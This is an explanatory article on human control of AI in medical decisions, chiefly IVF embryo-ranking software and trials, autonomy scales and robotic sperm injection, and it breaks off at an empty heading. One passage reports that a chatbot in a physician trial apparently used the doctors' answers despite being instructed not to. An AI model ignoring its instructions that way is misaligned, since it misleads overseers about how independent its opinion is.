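# Human control and responsibility when AI makes or shapes medical and reproductive decisions

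## What does it mean for a person to control an automated medical decision?

Medical software now does work that doctors and laboratory specialists used to do. Programs rank embryos in fertility clinics, adjust insulin doses and recommend prescription renewals, and surgical robots cut bone. Their developers and users usually describe these systems as tools under human control, with a qualified person making the final decision. How much control that person has depends on what they see, when they see it, and what happens if they do nothing.

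In vitro fertilisation (IVF), a fertility treatment, is one example. Laboratory staff fertilise eggs outside the body, and a doctor places an embryo in the uterus. A patient often has several embryos, so an embryologist, the laboratory specialist who handles eggs, sperm and embryos, has to choose which one to transfer first. Several companies sell programs that score each embryo from a photograph or a time-lapse video.

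### One program, four arrangements

Suppose four clinics buy the same program for scoring embryos. At the grade-first clinic, the embryologist examines the embryos and picks one before seeing the scores, and may then change the pick. At the score-first clinic, the embryologist sees the scores beside the images from the start. At the default clinic, the program recommends one embryo, which the clinic transfers once the embryologist clicks to approve it. At the audit clinic, the top-ranked embryo is transferred without anyone's approval, and an embryologist reviews a batch of past choices at the end of the month.

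Every clinic except the audit clinic can truthfully tell a patient that a human makes the final decision. But the embryologist at the grade-first clinic has their own opinion to compare with the score, while the embryologist at the default clinic may not have formed one and finds it easier to approve than to disagree. Real laboratories have reasons to drift towards the default arrangement. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) treats AI as an adjunct to embryo selection, but its *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) also raises the possibility that staff will "defer grading to the AI model". *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes the embryologist's role as moving from grading embryos to checking the program's output and deciding unusual cases.

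Researchers have tested how much the order matters, mostly outside fertility clinics. Radiologists call AI a "second reader" when they consult it after their own reading and a "concurrent reader" when they consult it during that reading (*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide). In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who searched 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Those who saw the program's flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who had to record a provisional answer first. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the flags, about 5% of those on which they and the program had disagreed. Answering first did not improve overall accuracy, which was 90% in that group, 91% in the other and 94% for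 the program alone. With so few participants, the six-point gap in agreement is suggestive at best.

Embryologists in a similar grade-first set-up behaved quite differently. Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, asked 19 of them to pick, from small sets of images, the embryo most likely to have the normal number of chromosomes, and then showed them a program's ranking. Many changed their minds, with no significant gain or loss. That is less odd than it sounds. The embryologists' first picks were right 49% of the time, the program's 52%, and random picks 40%, so switching from one opinion to the other could not achieve much. (Six of the researchers hold stakes in IVF technology companies, among them the owner of the ranking software.)

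When a program is much more accurate than the person using it, human judgement can make decisions less accurate. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) showed 61 embryologists 90 sets of four embryos, with one embryo in each set that had led to a pregnancy. The embryologists picked that embryo 38% of the time working alone and 50% of the time with the program's scores beside the images. The program's top choice was right 66% of the time, so the embryologists would have done better by always following it. The test somewhat favoured the program because the images came from the same clinics as its training data. Some of the researchers also work for the program's developer. The participants had ranked the same embryos before, so the study is an imperfect test of how people choose when they see the score first.

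Giving an opinion before the AI does not always help the doctor either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 US physicians, found average diagnostic scores of 85% when a chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The order made no significant difference overall, though the chatbot-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts showed signs that it had used those answers anyway, so a second opinion may be less independent than it looks, whether it comes from a doctor or a chatbot.

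### The vocabulary of oversight

Decision support is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation, which a person must turn into a decision. The grade-first, score-first and default clinics all use their program this way. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person approving each case, as at the audit clinic.

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they monitor the system as it acts and can step in. The audit clinic has neither arrangement, because its auditor learns of a bad choice weeks after the transfer and can only change how the clinic uses the program from then on. To put a human on the loop, the clinic would need someone who watches the choices as the program makes them and can halt a transfer.

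In escalation, the system hands a person any case that is uncertain or falls outside set limits, such as when an image is blurred or two embryos have almost the same score. This fails when the system's limits miss a case that needed a person. In an override, a person rejects or changes the system's output, so it depends on the person noticing when something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, makes people more likely to miss these errors.

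### Performing, deciding, stopping and answering

Performing a task, making the decision, being able to stop it and answering for it are four separate things, but people often discuss "control" without distinguishing them. Doctors have often handed over a task without losing anything they would miss. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls counting blood cells by eye at medical school, which took half an hour or more and produced many errors. A machine now counts the cells, and the doctor still decides what the count means for the patient.

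The TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip operations, is a harder case. Its software drafts a plan fitted to the patient's anatomy, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon makes the decision, but bases it on a plan that software drafted, and can stop the robot if they notice a problem in time. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated such machines as assistants under the surgeon's direct control, which leaves the surgeon responsible for the safety of the procedure. If a cut went wrong because the software had misread a scan, the surgeon might be held responsible for an error that the manufacturer was better able to prevent.

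The reverse happens at the audit clinic. The program's choice determines which embryo is transferred, and a doctor performs the transfer by hand. The embryologist on duty could stop it only if they happened to look, and the clinic has to explain itself to the patient.

### A scale of autonomy, and what it leaves out

Several organizations have tried to place such arrangements on a scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to report and bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by what the software produces and what the doctor must then do.

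| Category | What the software puts out | The doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, without a score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and reports on them |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score or a classification, without a conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Must implement or reject it |
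| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that is about to take effect | Has a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel it first, for example after an alert |
| Autonomous, level III | Treatment that the software starts by itself | Reviews performance; treatment continues unless the doctor intervenes |

An embryo score seems to belong in the augmentative row, and a recommendation of which embryo to transfer seems to belong at level I. Although level I is labeled "autonomous", it is still decision support by the definitions given earlier, because nothing happens until the doctor acts. The important change comes at level II, where a doctor's silence starts to count as consent. Level III is close to having a human on the loop. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, 43 billing codes now use these labels, including codes for insulin dosing.

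Surgical robots have their own scale, from 0 (no robot) to 5 (the robot performs the whole operation). At level 1 the surgeon controls every movement, and at level 2 the robot carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects. A level 3 robot proposes plans for the particular patient and executes the one the surgeon approves. At level 4 the robot chooses the best plan itself, still subject to approval, and may hand control back to the surgeon when its uncertainty exceeds safe limits. Lee and colleagues sorted 49 FDA-cleared robots and put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The bone-milling robot is one of the three at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, instead places robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. The two sources agree about what the robot does but differ on whether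 its level should reflect who plans the cut or who makes it.

Even an autonomy level that everyone accepted would not show how long a person has to act, whether the decision can be reversed, or whether the person has any information besides the machine's output. The AMA sets no minimum for its "reasonable opportunity", and an alert that gives a doctor a day is a different safeguard from one that gives ten seconds. An embryo that the program ranks second can stay in the freezer and be transferred months later, but nobody can recover a discarded embryo or put back milled bone. An embryologist can find a mistake in the ranking by studying the images, but with only the scores can do little more than check that the highest number came first. Lee and colleagues concede that levels of autonomy do not capture all risk, which depends on the procedure. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes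 a partial remedy that the FDA floated in August 2026, a scheme that rates generative AI by both what it does and the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

### An IVF cycle from start to finish

A cycle begins with ovarian stimulation, for which a doctor prescribes hormone injections that make several eggs mature at once. The patient usually injects herself at home. The doctor follows the eggs' growth by ultrasound and chooses the day for a final "trigger" injection. Developers have built software to advise on both the dose and the day. After the doctor collects the eggs with a needle, the embryologist prepares the sperm and either mixes them with the eggs or injects a single sperm into each egg (intracytoplasmic sperm injection, or ICSI). The next day the embryologist checks which eggs have fertilised, and the embryos grow in an incubator until they are blastocysts, about five to seven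 days old. The embryologist grades each blastocyst on how far it has expanded and the quality of its two groups of cells, the inner cell mass, which gives rise to the fetus, and the trophectoderm, which forms much of the placenta. Some patients also choose genetic testing, for which the embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo. *Revised guidelines for good practice in IVF laboratories* (2026), from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), has a separate section on this biopsy. The embryologist ranks the embryos, the doctor and patient decide which to transfer, the doctor places the embryo in the uterus, and the embryologist freezes the other usable ones.

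### How studies measure whether the machine is right

A test's sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it correctly clears. If the condition is rare, many of the test's alarms can be false even when both are high. The program that Fogliato and colleagues used had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 94%, but only about 7% of the possible findings were present, and nearly half of its flags were wrong. A radiologist who approved every flag would have been in the loop but would have accepted all of these false alarms.

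These measures need a known right answer, which is seldom available for embryos. As Kim and colleagues point out, a clinic finds out whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if it transfers that embryo. Trials therefore compare pregnancy rates between groups of patients. These are often non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the standard by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin is the largest drop in the pregnancy rate that the investigators will accept, and the new method passes only if the whole range of plausible results stays within it.

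The main trial of embryo ranking, published by Illingworth and colleagues in 2024, set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, meaning it had to rule out a pregnancy rate more than five points lower when a program chose the embryo. Dirican reports that 46.5% of women became pregnant when the program chose and 48.2% when embryologists graded by eye, a difference of 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better for the program. Because 7.7 is more than five, the trial did not show non-inferiority. Palmer and colleagues nonetheless cite it as showing non-inferiority. ASRM correctly reports that it did not, but adds that the trial showed no harm from using AI. That also overstates the result, because the interval includes a loss of nearly eight pregnancies per hundred women.

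## When software ranks embryos, what does the embryologist still decide?

The Illingworth trial tested iDAScore, which the IVF equipment maker Vitrolife sells as an add-on to its EmbryoScope incubator. A camera inside the incubator records the embryos as they grow, and iDAScore uses the time-lapse video to score each one. The software is meant to support the embryologist's decision, and the embryologist is free to reject its ranking. In the trial, however, clinics had to transfer the embryo with the highest score. The best evidence about iDAScore therefore comes from a setting where embryologists had much less say than they would when using it as intended.

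### From video to score

Vitrolife built the first version from the records of 115,832 embryos at 18 clinics. *Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the clinics had transferred 14,644 of these, of which 4,337 led to a fetal heartbeat. During training, a neural network processes a video of an embryo and estimates its chance of success. The training procedure compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts the network's internal settings to make the error a little smaller. It repeats this over thousands of videos, without anyone specifying which features of an embryo matter.

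To score a new embryo, the software uses 128 small images taken an hour apart, from about 12 to 140 hours after insemination. One part of the network detects patterns of shape and movement over short stretches of the video. Another combines these patterns across the whole sequence, so an odd cell division on the second day can count for more or less depending on what follows. The network produces a score from 1.0 to 9.9, which the software can use to rank a patient's embryos.

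iDAScore's scores are useful only for comparing embryos, and mainly embryos from the same patient. A score of 9 does not mean a 90% chance of pregnancy. In the trial's iDAScore group, half of the transferred embryos scored 9.3 or more, but fewer than half of the women became pregnant.

### What the score leaves out

iDAScore uses no information about the patient: her age, her medical history, the state of her uterus. That matters less than it might seem, because a patient's embryos from one cycle share all of these. The embryos do differ in their chromosomes, and an embryo with the wrong number seldom leads to a birth. A camera cannot photograph chromosomes, so the program can pick up only whatever traces they leave in the embryo's appearance and growth.

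Cimadomo and colleagues, some of whom work for Vitrolife, checked how strong those traces are. They ran iDAScore on videos of 3,604 blastocysts from which a clinic in Rome had already sent cells for genetic testing. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen chromosomally normal embryo scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC was 0.60 for iDAScore and 0.66 for the embryologists' grades. For predicting which chromosomally normal embryos would lead to a live birth, iDAScore's AUC was 0.66, about as good as the embryologists'.

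The score also overlaps heavily with what embryologists already look for. Embryos that became full blastocysts on day five averaged 8.2, those that took until day six averaged 5.6, and those that took until day seven averaged 3.9. Embryos with better grades also scored higher. Among embryos that embryologists had put in the same quality group, the score did not help distinguish normal from abnormal chromosomes. Even so, following the score would often have changed the order of transfer. In 202 cycles with at least two normal embryos and at least one birth, iDAScore's ranking would have differed from the embryologists' 48% of the time.

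An AUC of 0.66 is much lower than the 0.93 reported by the developers of IVY, an earlier embryo-scoring system. In *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), Afnan, Rudin and colleagues relay an explanation for the difference: most of the embryos in IVY's training and test data were so poor that any embryologist would have discarded them. Separating those embryos from promising ones is easy and produces a high AUC, but a clinic needs help choosing among the promising ones.

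### How often embryologists disagree

Developers often justify these programs by pointing out that embryologists disagree with each other. In *Inter-observer and intra-observer agreement between embryologists*, Storr, Venetis and colleagues (2017) asked embryologists to choose one day-five embryo for transfer, and judged their agreement "generally good, although not optimal". Dirican gives the figure usually quoted from this study, which is that ten experienced embryologists all agreed in only half of 100 cases.

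That sounds worse than it is, because one dissenter among ten breaks unanimity. If each embryologist independently picked the group's favourite 93% of the time, all ten would agree in only about half of cases. In reality, the disagreements probably cluster where two embryos look equally good, and the choice between them may not matter much.

A newer study used a smaller panel of five embryologists. It was part of the evidence for Embryo Predict, a program from the US company Alife Health that scores still images, and the FDA (2026) published the results when it cleared the program in May. Each embryologist chose an embryo for 1,257 simulated patients, which the researchers created from 438 real embryos with known outcomes. The embryologists disagreed in 35% of cases, and in 44% of cases with three or more embryos. In 6% of cases the leading embryos had identical grades, so choosing by grade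 meant picking one at random.

Software gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, which removes disagreement but doesn't necessarily lead to good choices. In simulated cases, the embryos Embryo Predict picked had led to pregnancy 62.3% of the time, and those the embryologists picked, 61.0%. Of the 438 embryos in the pool, 62.6% had led to pregnancy. Unless the embryos that had led to pregnancy appeared less often than the others in the simulated cases, neither the program nor the embryologists did better than random choice.

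Software and embryologists have both done better in other comparisons. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* used 1,681 pairs of embryos, each with one success and one failure, so guessing would be right half the time. The AI model picked the successful embryo in 70.1% of pairs, a consensus of experts in 69.5%, and the average embryologist in 67.7%. The model beat 14 of the 20 embryologists. An embryologist can apparently get most of the model's advantage by asking colleagues, though few laboratories have a panel of experts available every day.

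### The Illingworth trial

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that recruited 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each woman had at least two early blastocysts on day five, so there was a choice between embryos. The trial excluded women using donated eggs or planning genetic tests on their embryos.

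For every patient, an embryologist graded the embryos by eye, using a ranking scheme common to all the clinics, and recorded which one they would transfer. A computer assigned the patient to a group only after the embryologist had recorded this choice. In the control group, the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice. In the other group, the embryologist ran the iDAScore software and the clinic transferred the embryo with the highest score. Neither the patient nor her doctor knew which method was used.

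This is a clean comparison of a program with an embryologist, but it does not test the two working together. The protocol had no provision for an embryologist who thought the top-scoring embryo was the wrong choice, and Illingworth and colleagues report no override rate. According to the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020), the software would stay locked unless the computer had assigned the patient to the software group. In this trial iDAScore came close to being autonomous, although an embryologist operated it.

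The trial did not show that iDAScore was non-inferior to the embryologists within its five-point margin. In the iDAScore group, 248 of 533 women became pregnant (46.5%), compared with 257 of 533 in the control group (48.2%). The difference was −1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.7 to 4.3. Because the interval includes zero, the trial also did not show that iDAScore was worse. Dirican writes that the AI group "was not inferior either", but the trial did not rule out a pregnancy rate more than five points lower with iDAScore.

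The live birth rate was also lower in the iDAScore group, at 39.8% of first transfers compared with 43.5% in the control group. The interval for the difference ran from about ten percentage points worse to two points better. In a Medical Xpress article (2024), the trial's researchers said there was "virtually no difference" between the two methods. That may turn out to be true, but a loss of about four births per hundred first transfers would matter to a clinic.

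The trial was too small to establish that iDAScore was non-inferior. The researchers had planned for a pregnancy rate of about 35% in the control group and a rate five percentage points higher with iDAScore. The control group did far better than expected, perhaps because the common ranking scheme had made the embryologists more careful, and iDAScore showed no advantage. Because the confidence interval extended six points either side of the result, iDAScore could have been shown to be non-inferior only if its pregnancy rate had been at least a point higher than the control group's. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that confirming non-inferiority would take about 7,800 patients if the true difference is −1.7 points, which they consider impractical.

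The program and the embryologist agreed on the first choice for 344 of the 523 women in the iDAScore group (65.8%), so the software changed which embryo was transferred for only the remaining third. The trial cannot establish whether the 1.7-point difference is real. If it is, it must come almost entirely from that third, among whom it would amount to about five points.

Among women who had a fresh transfer, 48.1% became pregnant in the iDAScore group and 44.5% in the control group. Among women whose clinics froze all their embryos and transferred one later, the figures were 49.5% and 61.3%, a statistically significant difference in the embryologists' favour. These women had more blastocysts to choose from, an average of seven compared with about four, and a ranking program ought to be useful when there is more choice. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that iDAScore may favour embryos that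 cope badly with freezing and thawing. They also say that the finding could be chance, and the control group's 61.3% was unusually high.

The program's clearest advantage was speed. In a side study of 38 patients at three laboratories, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds on average with iDAScore and 208 seconds by eye. Both times were measured from opening the patient's file to picking an embryo, so the software saved about three minutes per patient. (Dirican gives the 208 seconds as a time per embryo, which would make the saving several times larger.) A clinic saves this time only if its embryologists stop grading by eye. If they form their own opinion before looking at the score, as they did in the trial, the software adds 21 seconds.

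Vitrolife funded the trial, and its employees helped design it and write it up, although independent organisations collected and analysed the data. The result did not favour the company's product, so there is little apparent bias in the main finding.

### A trial that allowed overrides

LOTUS, a newer trial run at seven US clinics between 2022 and 2024, tested Embryo Predict in conditions closer to normal use. In one group, embryologists chose embryos by their usual grades. In the other, they graded the embryos first, then looked at the program's scores and normally chose the highest-scoring embryo, but they or the doctor could override the program's ranking. According to the FDA's summary, 72.9% of women became pregnant with the program's help and 68.0% without it, a difference of 4.9 percentage points (interval −5.7 to 15.6).

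LOTUS met its target, but the Illingworth trial of iDAScore did not. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, concludes from this that clinics should judge each product separately. That is sensible, but the trials conflict less than their verdicts suggest. LOTUS allowed a margin of ten points, while the Illingworth trial allowed five. LOTUS would have failed with a five-point margin, because its interval extends to −5.7, and iDAScore would have passed with a ten-point margin. LOTUS was also much smaller, with 444 women enrolled and a main analysis of the 283 who had at least two suitable embryos. The FDA states in its summary that the data do not support a claim of better pregnancy rates.

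In LOTUS, the clinic overrode the software's ranking in 25 of 133 cases, transferring an embryo other than the one with the highest score. In 12 of these cases the chosen embryo scored within 0.1 of the top score on the program's scale from 0 to 1, and 75% of the women became pregnant. In the other 13 the gap was larger, and 77% became pregnant. Both rates are slightly above the rate for the whole group, so there is no sign that overriding did harm. But one pregnancy more or less would change either rate by about eight percentage points, and nobody knows how the rejected embryos would have done.

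In 255 of the simulated cases, all five embryologists chose the same embryo and Embryo Predict chose a different one. The program's choice had led to pregnancy 63% of the time, compared with 55% for the embryologists' choice. These cases reused the same 438 embryos, so the result is less certain than it would be with 255 independent cases. Still, unanimous agreement among embryologists may not be a good reason to override the program.

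Illingworth and colleagues cite two earlier trials of simpler scoring methods, neither of which found a difference in ongoing pregnancies. A trial registered in 2026, *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer*, addresses the problem of chromosomes directly. Its program combines the embryo's appearance with DNA fragments the embryo sheds into the fluid around it. The investigators plan to enrol 520 women who are over 35 or have had repeated miscarriages.

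### What happens when embryologists see the score

The study by Palmer and colleagues shows how hard it is to use a second opinion well. In it, 19 embryologists looked for chromosomally normal embryos with the help of ERICA, a ranking program that its developers had trained on 840 still images. Each participant worked through up to 150 simulated cycles, five a day to limit fatigue, with a handful of images in each. They ranked the embryos, saw ERICA's labels ("optimal", "good", "fair" or "poor"), and then chose one to transfer. If it was abnormal, the software prompted them to try again.

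Embryologists then changed their minds many times, but the changes roughly cancelled out, with some switching from an abnormal embryo to a normal one and others doing the opposite. Experience made no significant difference. Senior embryologists may have changed their minds less often and made fewer harmful changes, but each group had only six or seven people.

The labels showed an embryologist when ERICA's choice differed from their own, but not which choice was right. An embryologist who knows only that a slightly more accurate program has ranked another embryo higher can do no better than follow the program every time. To do better, the embryologist has to know when the program is likely to be wrong, for instance because an image is out of focus or the embryo has developed unusually.

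Embryologists sometimes benefit from a program's advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* (Mrugacz, Mospinek and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Fitz and colleagues in which AI assistance helped embryologists pick embryos with a high potential to implant.

### How much does the order matter?

Suppose a patient has three embryos, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of leading to a birth. The chances are independent, and the clinic transfers the embryos one at a time until she has a baby or runs out of embryos. All three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so her total chance of a birth is 72%. The order of transfer doesn't change this total, because the three probabilities can be multiplied in any order.

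The order changes how long she waits. If the best embryo goes first, she always has one transfer, needs a second transfer 50% of the time, and needs a third 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). That averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.85 transfers. If the worst goes first, the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.56 = 2.36. The worst possible ranking therefore adds about half a transfer on average. A more realistic mistake, swapping the best embryo with the second best, adds a fifth of a transfer.

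| Order of transfer | Chance of a birth if she stops after one | After two | After all three | Average transfers if she continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 65% | 72% | 1.85 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 30% | 65% | 72% | 2.05 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 44% | 72% | 2.36 |

Some patients stop early because they run out of money or can't face another failure. For a woman who has only one transfer, the ranking determines whether her chance of success is 50% or 20%. Dirican argues that changing the order of transfer cannot change the cumulative chance of a birth. That is right for patients who use every embryo, provided that waiting does no harm. But an embryo may not survive thawing, and the patient's health may change while she waits.

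Discarding an embryo does reduce her total chance. If the laboratory discards the 20% embryo, her chance falls from 72% to 65%. If it discards the 50% embryo by mistake, her chance falls to 44%, and reordering the remaining embryos cannot restore it.

The embryologist's more consequential decision may come before the ranking, when they choose which embryos to keep. Palmer and colleagues note that clinics follow their own rules on whether to transfer, freeze or discard poor-looking embryos, and that these embryos sometimes produce babies. Both large trials left this decision mostly to people. Embryo Predict scores only embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable for transfer. In the Illingworth trial, clinics kept every embryo that met their usual standard, plus some others that iDAScore had scored at 5 or more, so the software could increase the number of embryos frozen but not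 reduce it. Women in the iDAScore group had an average of 4.8 embryos frozen, compared with 4.1 in the control group, though the iDAScore group also had slightly more blastocysts to begin with.

Discarding embryos that score below a cut-off would be much more dangerous than what these trials tested. Because the software's AUC is around 0.66, a clinic that did this would discard many embryos that could have become children.

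### Should embryologists be able to see the reasons?

Afnan and colleagues, a group that includes clinicians, computer scientists and philosophers, argue that clinics should use interpretable models, which designers constrain so that a person can follow how they reach a result. They oppose "black-box" models, whose workings are either too complicated for anyone to follow or a company secret. Their core argument is that an embryologist who could see why a program ranked one embryo above another would be in a better position to disagree with it.

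An interpretable model might measure several features of the embryo separately, let the embryologist check each measurement, and then add up points by a simple rule. Or it might mark the parts of an image that resemble earlier embryos whose outcomes the clinic knows. iDAScore and Embryo Predict give the embryologist only a number, with neither the separate measurements nor the marked image.

Afnan and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody notices. A model might, in effect, learn to estimate the mother's age from a picture of the embryo. Younger women become pregnant more often, so the model would do well in a test on embryos from many women. But it would be useless in the clinic, where the embryologist compares embryos from the same woman. If the embryologist could see that the model was relying on signs of age, they would know to ignore its ranking.

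This clever example doesn't quite prove the need for interpretability, because a test that compared only embryos from the same woman would also expose the fault, without anyone having to understand the model. The other example is harder to answer. Someone changes a camera setting in the laboratory, and the model then misreads the shape of embryos. A trial at other clinics years earlier could not have revealed this, but an embryologist who saw the model label a round embryo as oval would catch the error that morning.

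Afnan and colleagues also predict what they call "machine paternalism". Companies sell these programs as aids, and the clinician officially makes the decision, but clinicians will find it hard to argue with a number that comes without reasons. A clinician who overrides it and turns out to be wrong may face legal trouble. Afnan and colleagues conclude that a black box replaces human judgement, and that accepting its recommendation is "all-or-nothing".

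The LOTUS trial suggests that Afnan and colleagues' prediction is too strong. Embryo Predict is a black box by their definition, yet clinics rejected its top-ranked embryo in nearly one case in five. The embryologists in the trial had graded the embryos themselves before they saw the scores, which gave them a basis for disagreeing with the software. A laboratory that stopped grading by eye to save three minutes would lose that basis, and its practice might move closer to what Afnan and colleagues predicted.

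One objection is that patients want a baby, so a model that leads to more births is better even if no one can explain it. Afnan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the risks, the benefits and the confidence behind them matter to a patient's decision, but the basis of a prediction, such as how fast the cells divide, does not. They also admit that embryologists' judgements, though easy to explain, do not predict births very well. They want randomised trials of both interpretable models and black boxes. ASRM likewise calls for testing in real use, preferably by randomised trial.

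Choosing between black-box and interpretable models would be easy if the interpretable ones were just as accurate. Afnan and colleagues see no reason to expect a loss of accuracy, citing results on standard image-recognition tests, but in 2021 they knew of no full application of modern interpretable methods to IVF. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection*, a later review, reports emerging evidence that black-box models do worse than simpler, more interpretable ones. This still needs to be confirmed in trials like those iDAScore has been through. If it is, clinics would have little reason to accept a black-box model.

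A partial explanation may not be enough. Some developers produce heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influence a score, but Illingworth and colleagues say the clinical value of these maps needs more study. They take some reassurance from the strong correlation between iDAScore's results and conventional grades, which suggests that it relies on similar features. But embryologists most need an explanation for the third of patients in whom the program's first choice differs from their own, and a correlation across all embryos can't show which choice is right in those cases.

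The outcomes argument also depends on good evidence about outcomes, and there may never be enough of it for embryo selection. A difference of one or two percentage points matters to patients, but detecting a difference that small takes data from thousands of patients, and the software changes in the meantime. The Illingworth trial tested version 1 of iDAScore, and Chang reports that Vitrolife now offers version 2.

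Pregnancy and birth rates seem clearly more important than explanations when a clinic is deciding whether to buy a program. But an embryologist deciding whether to believe the program about a particular embryo has no outcome to go on, and an explanation might help. Testing this would take a trial that gave embryologists the same program with and without its reasons and counted how often their overrides were right. Neither the Illingworth trial nor LOTUS made that comparison.

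## How much of the IVF laboratory can run without a person?

When a machine acts rather than advises, some of its errors are permanent, and a supervisor has only seconds to prevent them. For example, a robot that injects an egg badly can destroy it, while a program that ranks embryos badly usually causes a delay for the patient.

Developers have put much of their effort into ICSI, the injection of a single sperm into an egg. In manual ICSI, an embryologist picks a sperm under the microscope, immobilises it and draws it into a fine needle. They then hold the egg steady with a second pipette, push the needle through the egg's shell and inner membrane, and release the sperm.

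### The first babies from a robot

The first robot to inject eggs that led to births automated mainly the end of this sequence. *First babies conceived with Automated Intracytoplasmic Sperm Injection* (Costa-Borges, Munné and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that moved the needle forward and pierced the egg's shell and membrane with rapid mechanical pulses. *Inside the clinic where AI and robots are creating babies*, a Washington Post report by Dwoskin and Murphy, says that 13 of the 14 eggs injected by the robot fertilised, compared with 16 of 18 injected by hand. According to Remembryo's *First births using automated ICSI robot reported*, two patients received embryos from the robot-injected eggs, and two healthy babies were born.

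The robot used for these births came from Overture Life, a company that started in Spain. VIVA's *The First Babies Born from Sperm Robot, Marks Fertility Breakthrough* names Overture as the developer and Munné, one of the paper's authors, as Overture's chief geneticist. Dwoskin and Murphy also credit Overture, but Dirican credits engineers from Conceivable Life Sciences, a competitor in New York. The mix-up is understandable because Costa-Borges later co-wrote Conceivable's main papers, but it makes Conceivable's record look longer than it is and hides that two companies have separately produced babies this way.

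### An operator 3,700 km away

Conceivable's own first birth came from a system that handled more of the procedure. Mendizabal-Ruiz and colleagues reported it in 2025. The patient was 40 and used donor eggs at a clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico. The operator was in New York, about 3,700 km away.

Staff in Guadalajara had to strip the surrounding cells from the eggs, prepare the dish and set up the microscope before the operator could start, according to Remembryo's *Live birth reported from remotely operated automated ICSI system*. The operator then gave commands through a computer, such as "Immobilize sperm" and "Penetrate egg".

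A program called SiD tracked the sperm in the dish and ranked them for selection. The operator could watch by video link, but watching is a weak check on the choice, because the operator would have to compare the selected sperm with all the others swimming past.

Next the system fired a laser at the sperm's midsection to immobilise it, then drew it into the needle. Here the operator can confirm a definite result, because movement is easy to see, and the laser can fire again if the sperm is still moving. Dwoskin and Murphy report that Conceivable's engineers found one pulse was not enough, so the system now uses two.

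A second program found the egg and calculated how to line it up with the pipette that holds it. The system then pierced the egg and released the sperm. In early tests the sperm sometimes stuck in the needle. The engineers watched hours of video of embryologists, noticed that they shook the needle slightly before withdrawing it, and programmed the robot to do the same. An operator can try again if the sperm sticks, but by the time they see the needle tear the egg, it is too late to prevent the damage.

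The machine injected five eggs and embryologists injected three by hand. Four of the machine-injected eggs fertilised, as did all three injected by hand, and each group produced two usable blastocysts. Zurowska, in *World's First Live Birth Achieved Through Remotely Operated ICSI System*, adds that the first transfer from the automated group failed. A second embryo, frozen and thawed, led to the birth of a healthy boy. One unfertilised egg accounts for the whole difference in fertilisation rates, so the case shows that the method can work but is too small to show how well.

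It was also slow, averaging 9 minutes 56 seconds per automated injection, compared with 1 minute 22 seconds by hand. Contemporary OB/GYN's *First baby born via fully automated ICSI system* (2025) calls this "slightly longer", though it is about seven times as long. A slow machine could still save labour if one person supervised several at once, but this one occupied an operator in New York as well as staff in Guadalajara.

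### Did half the steps run by themselves?

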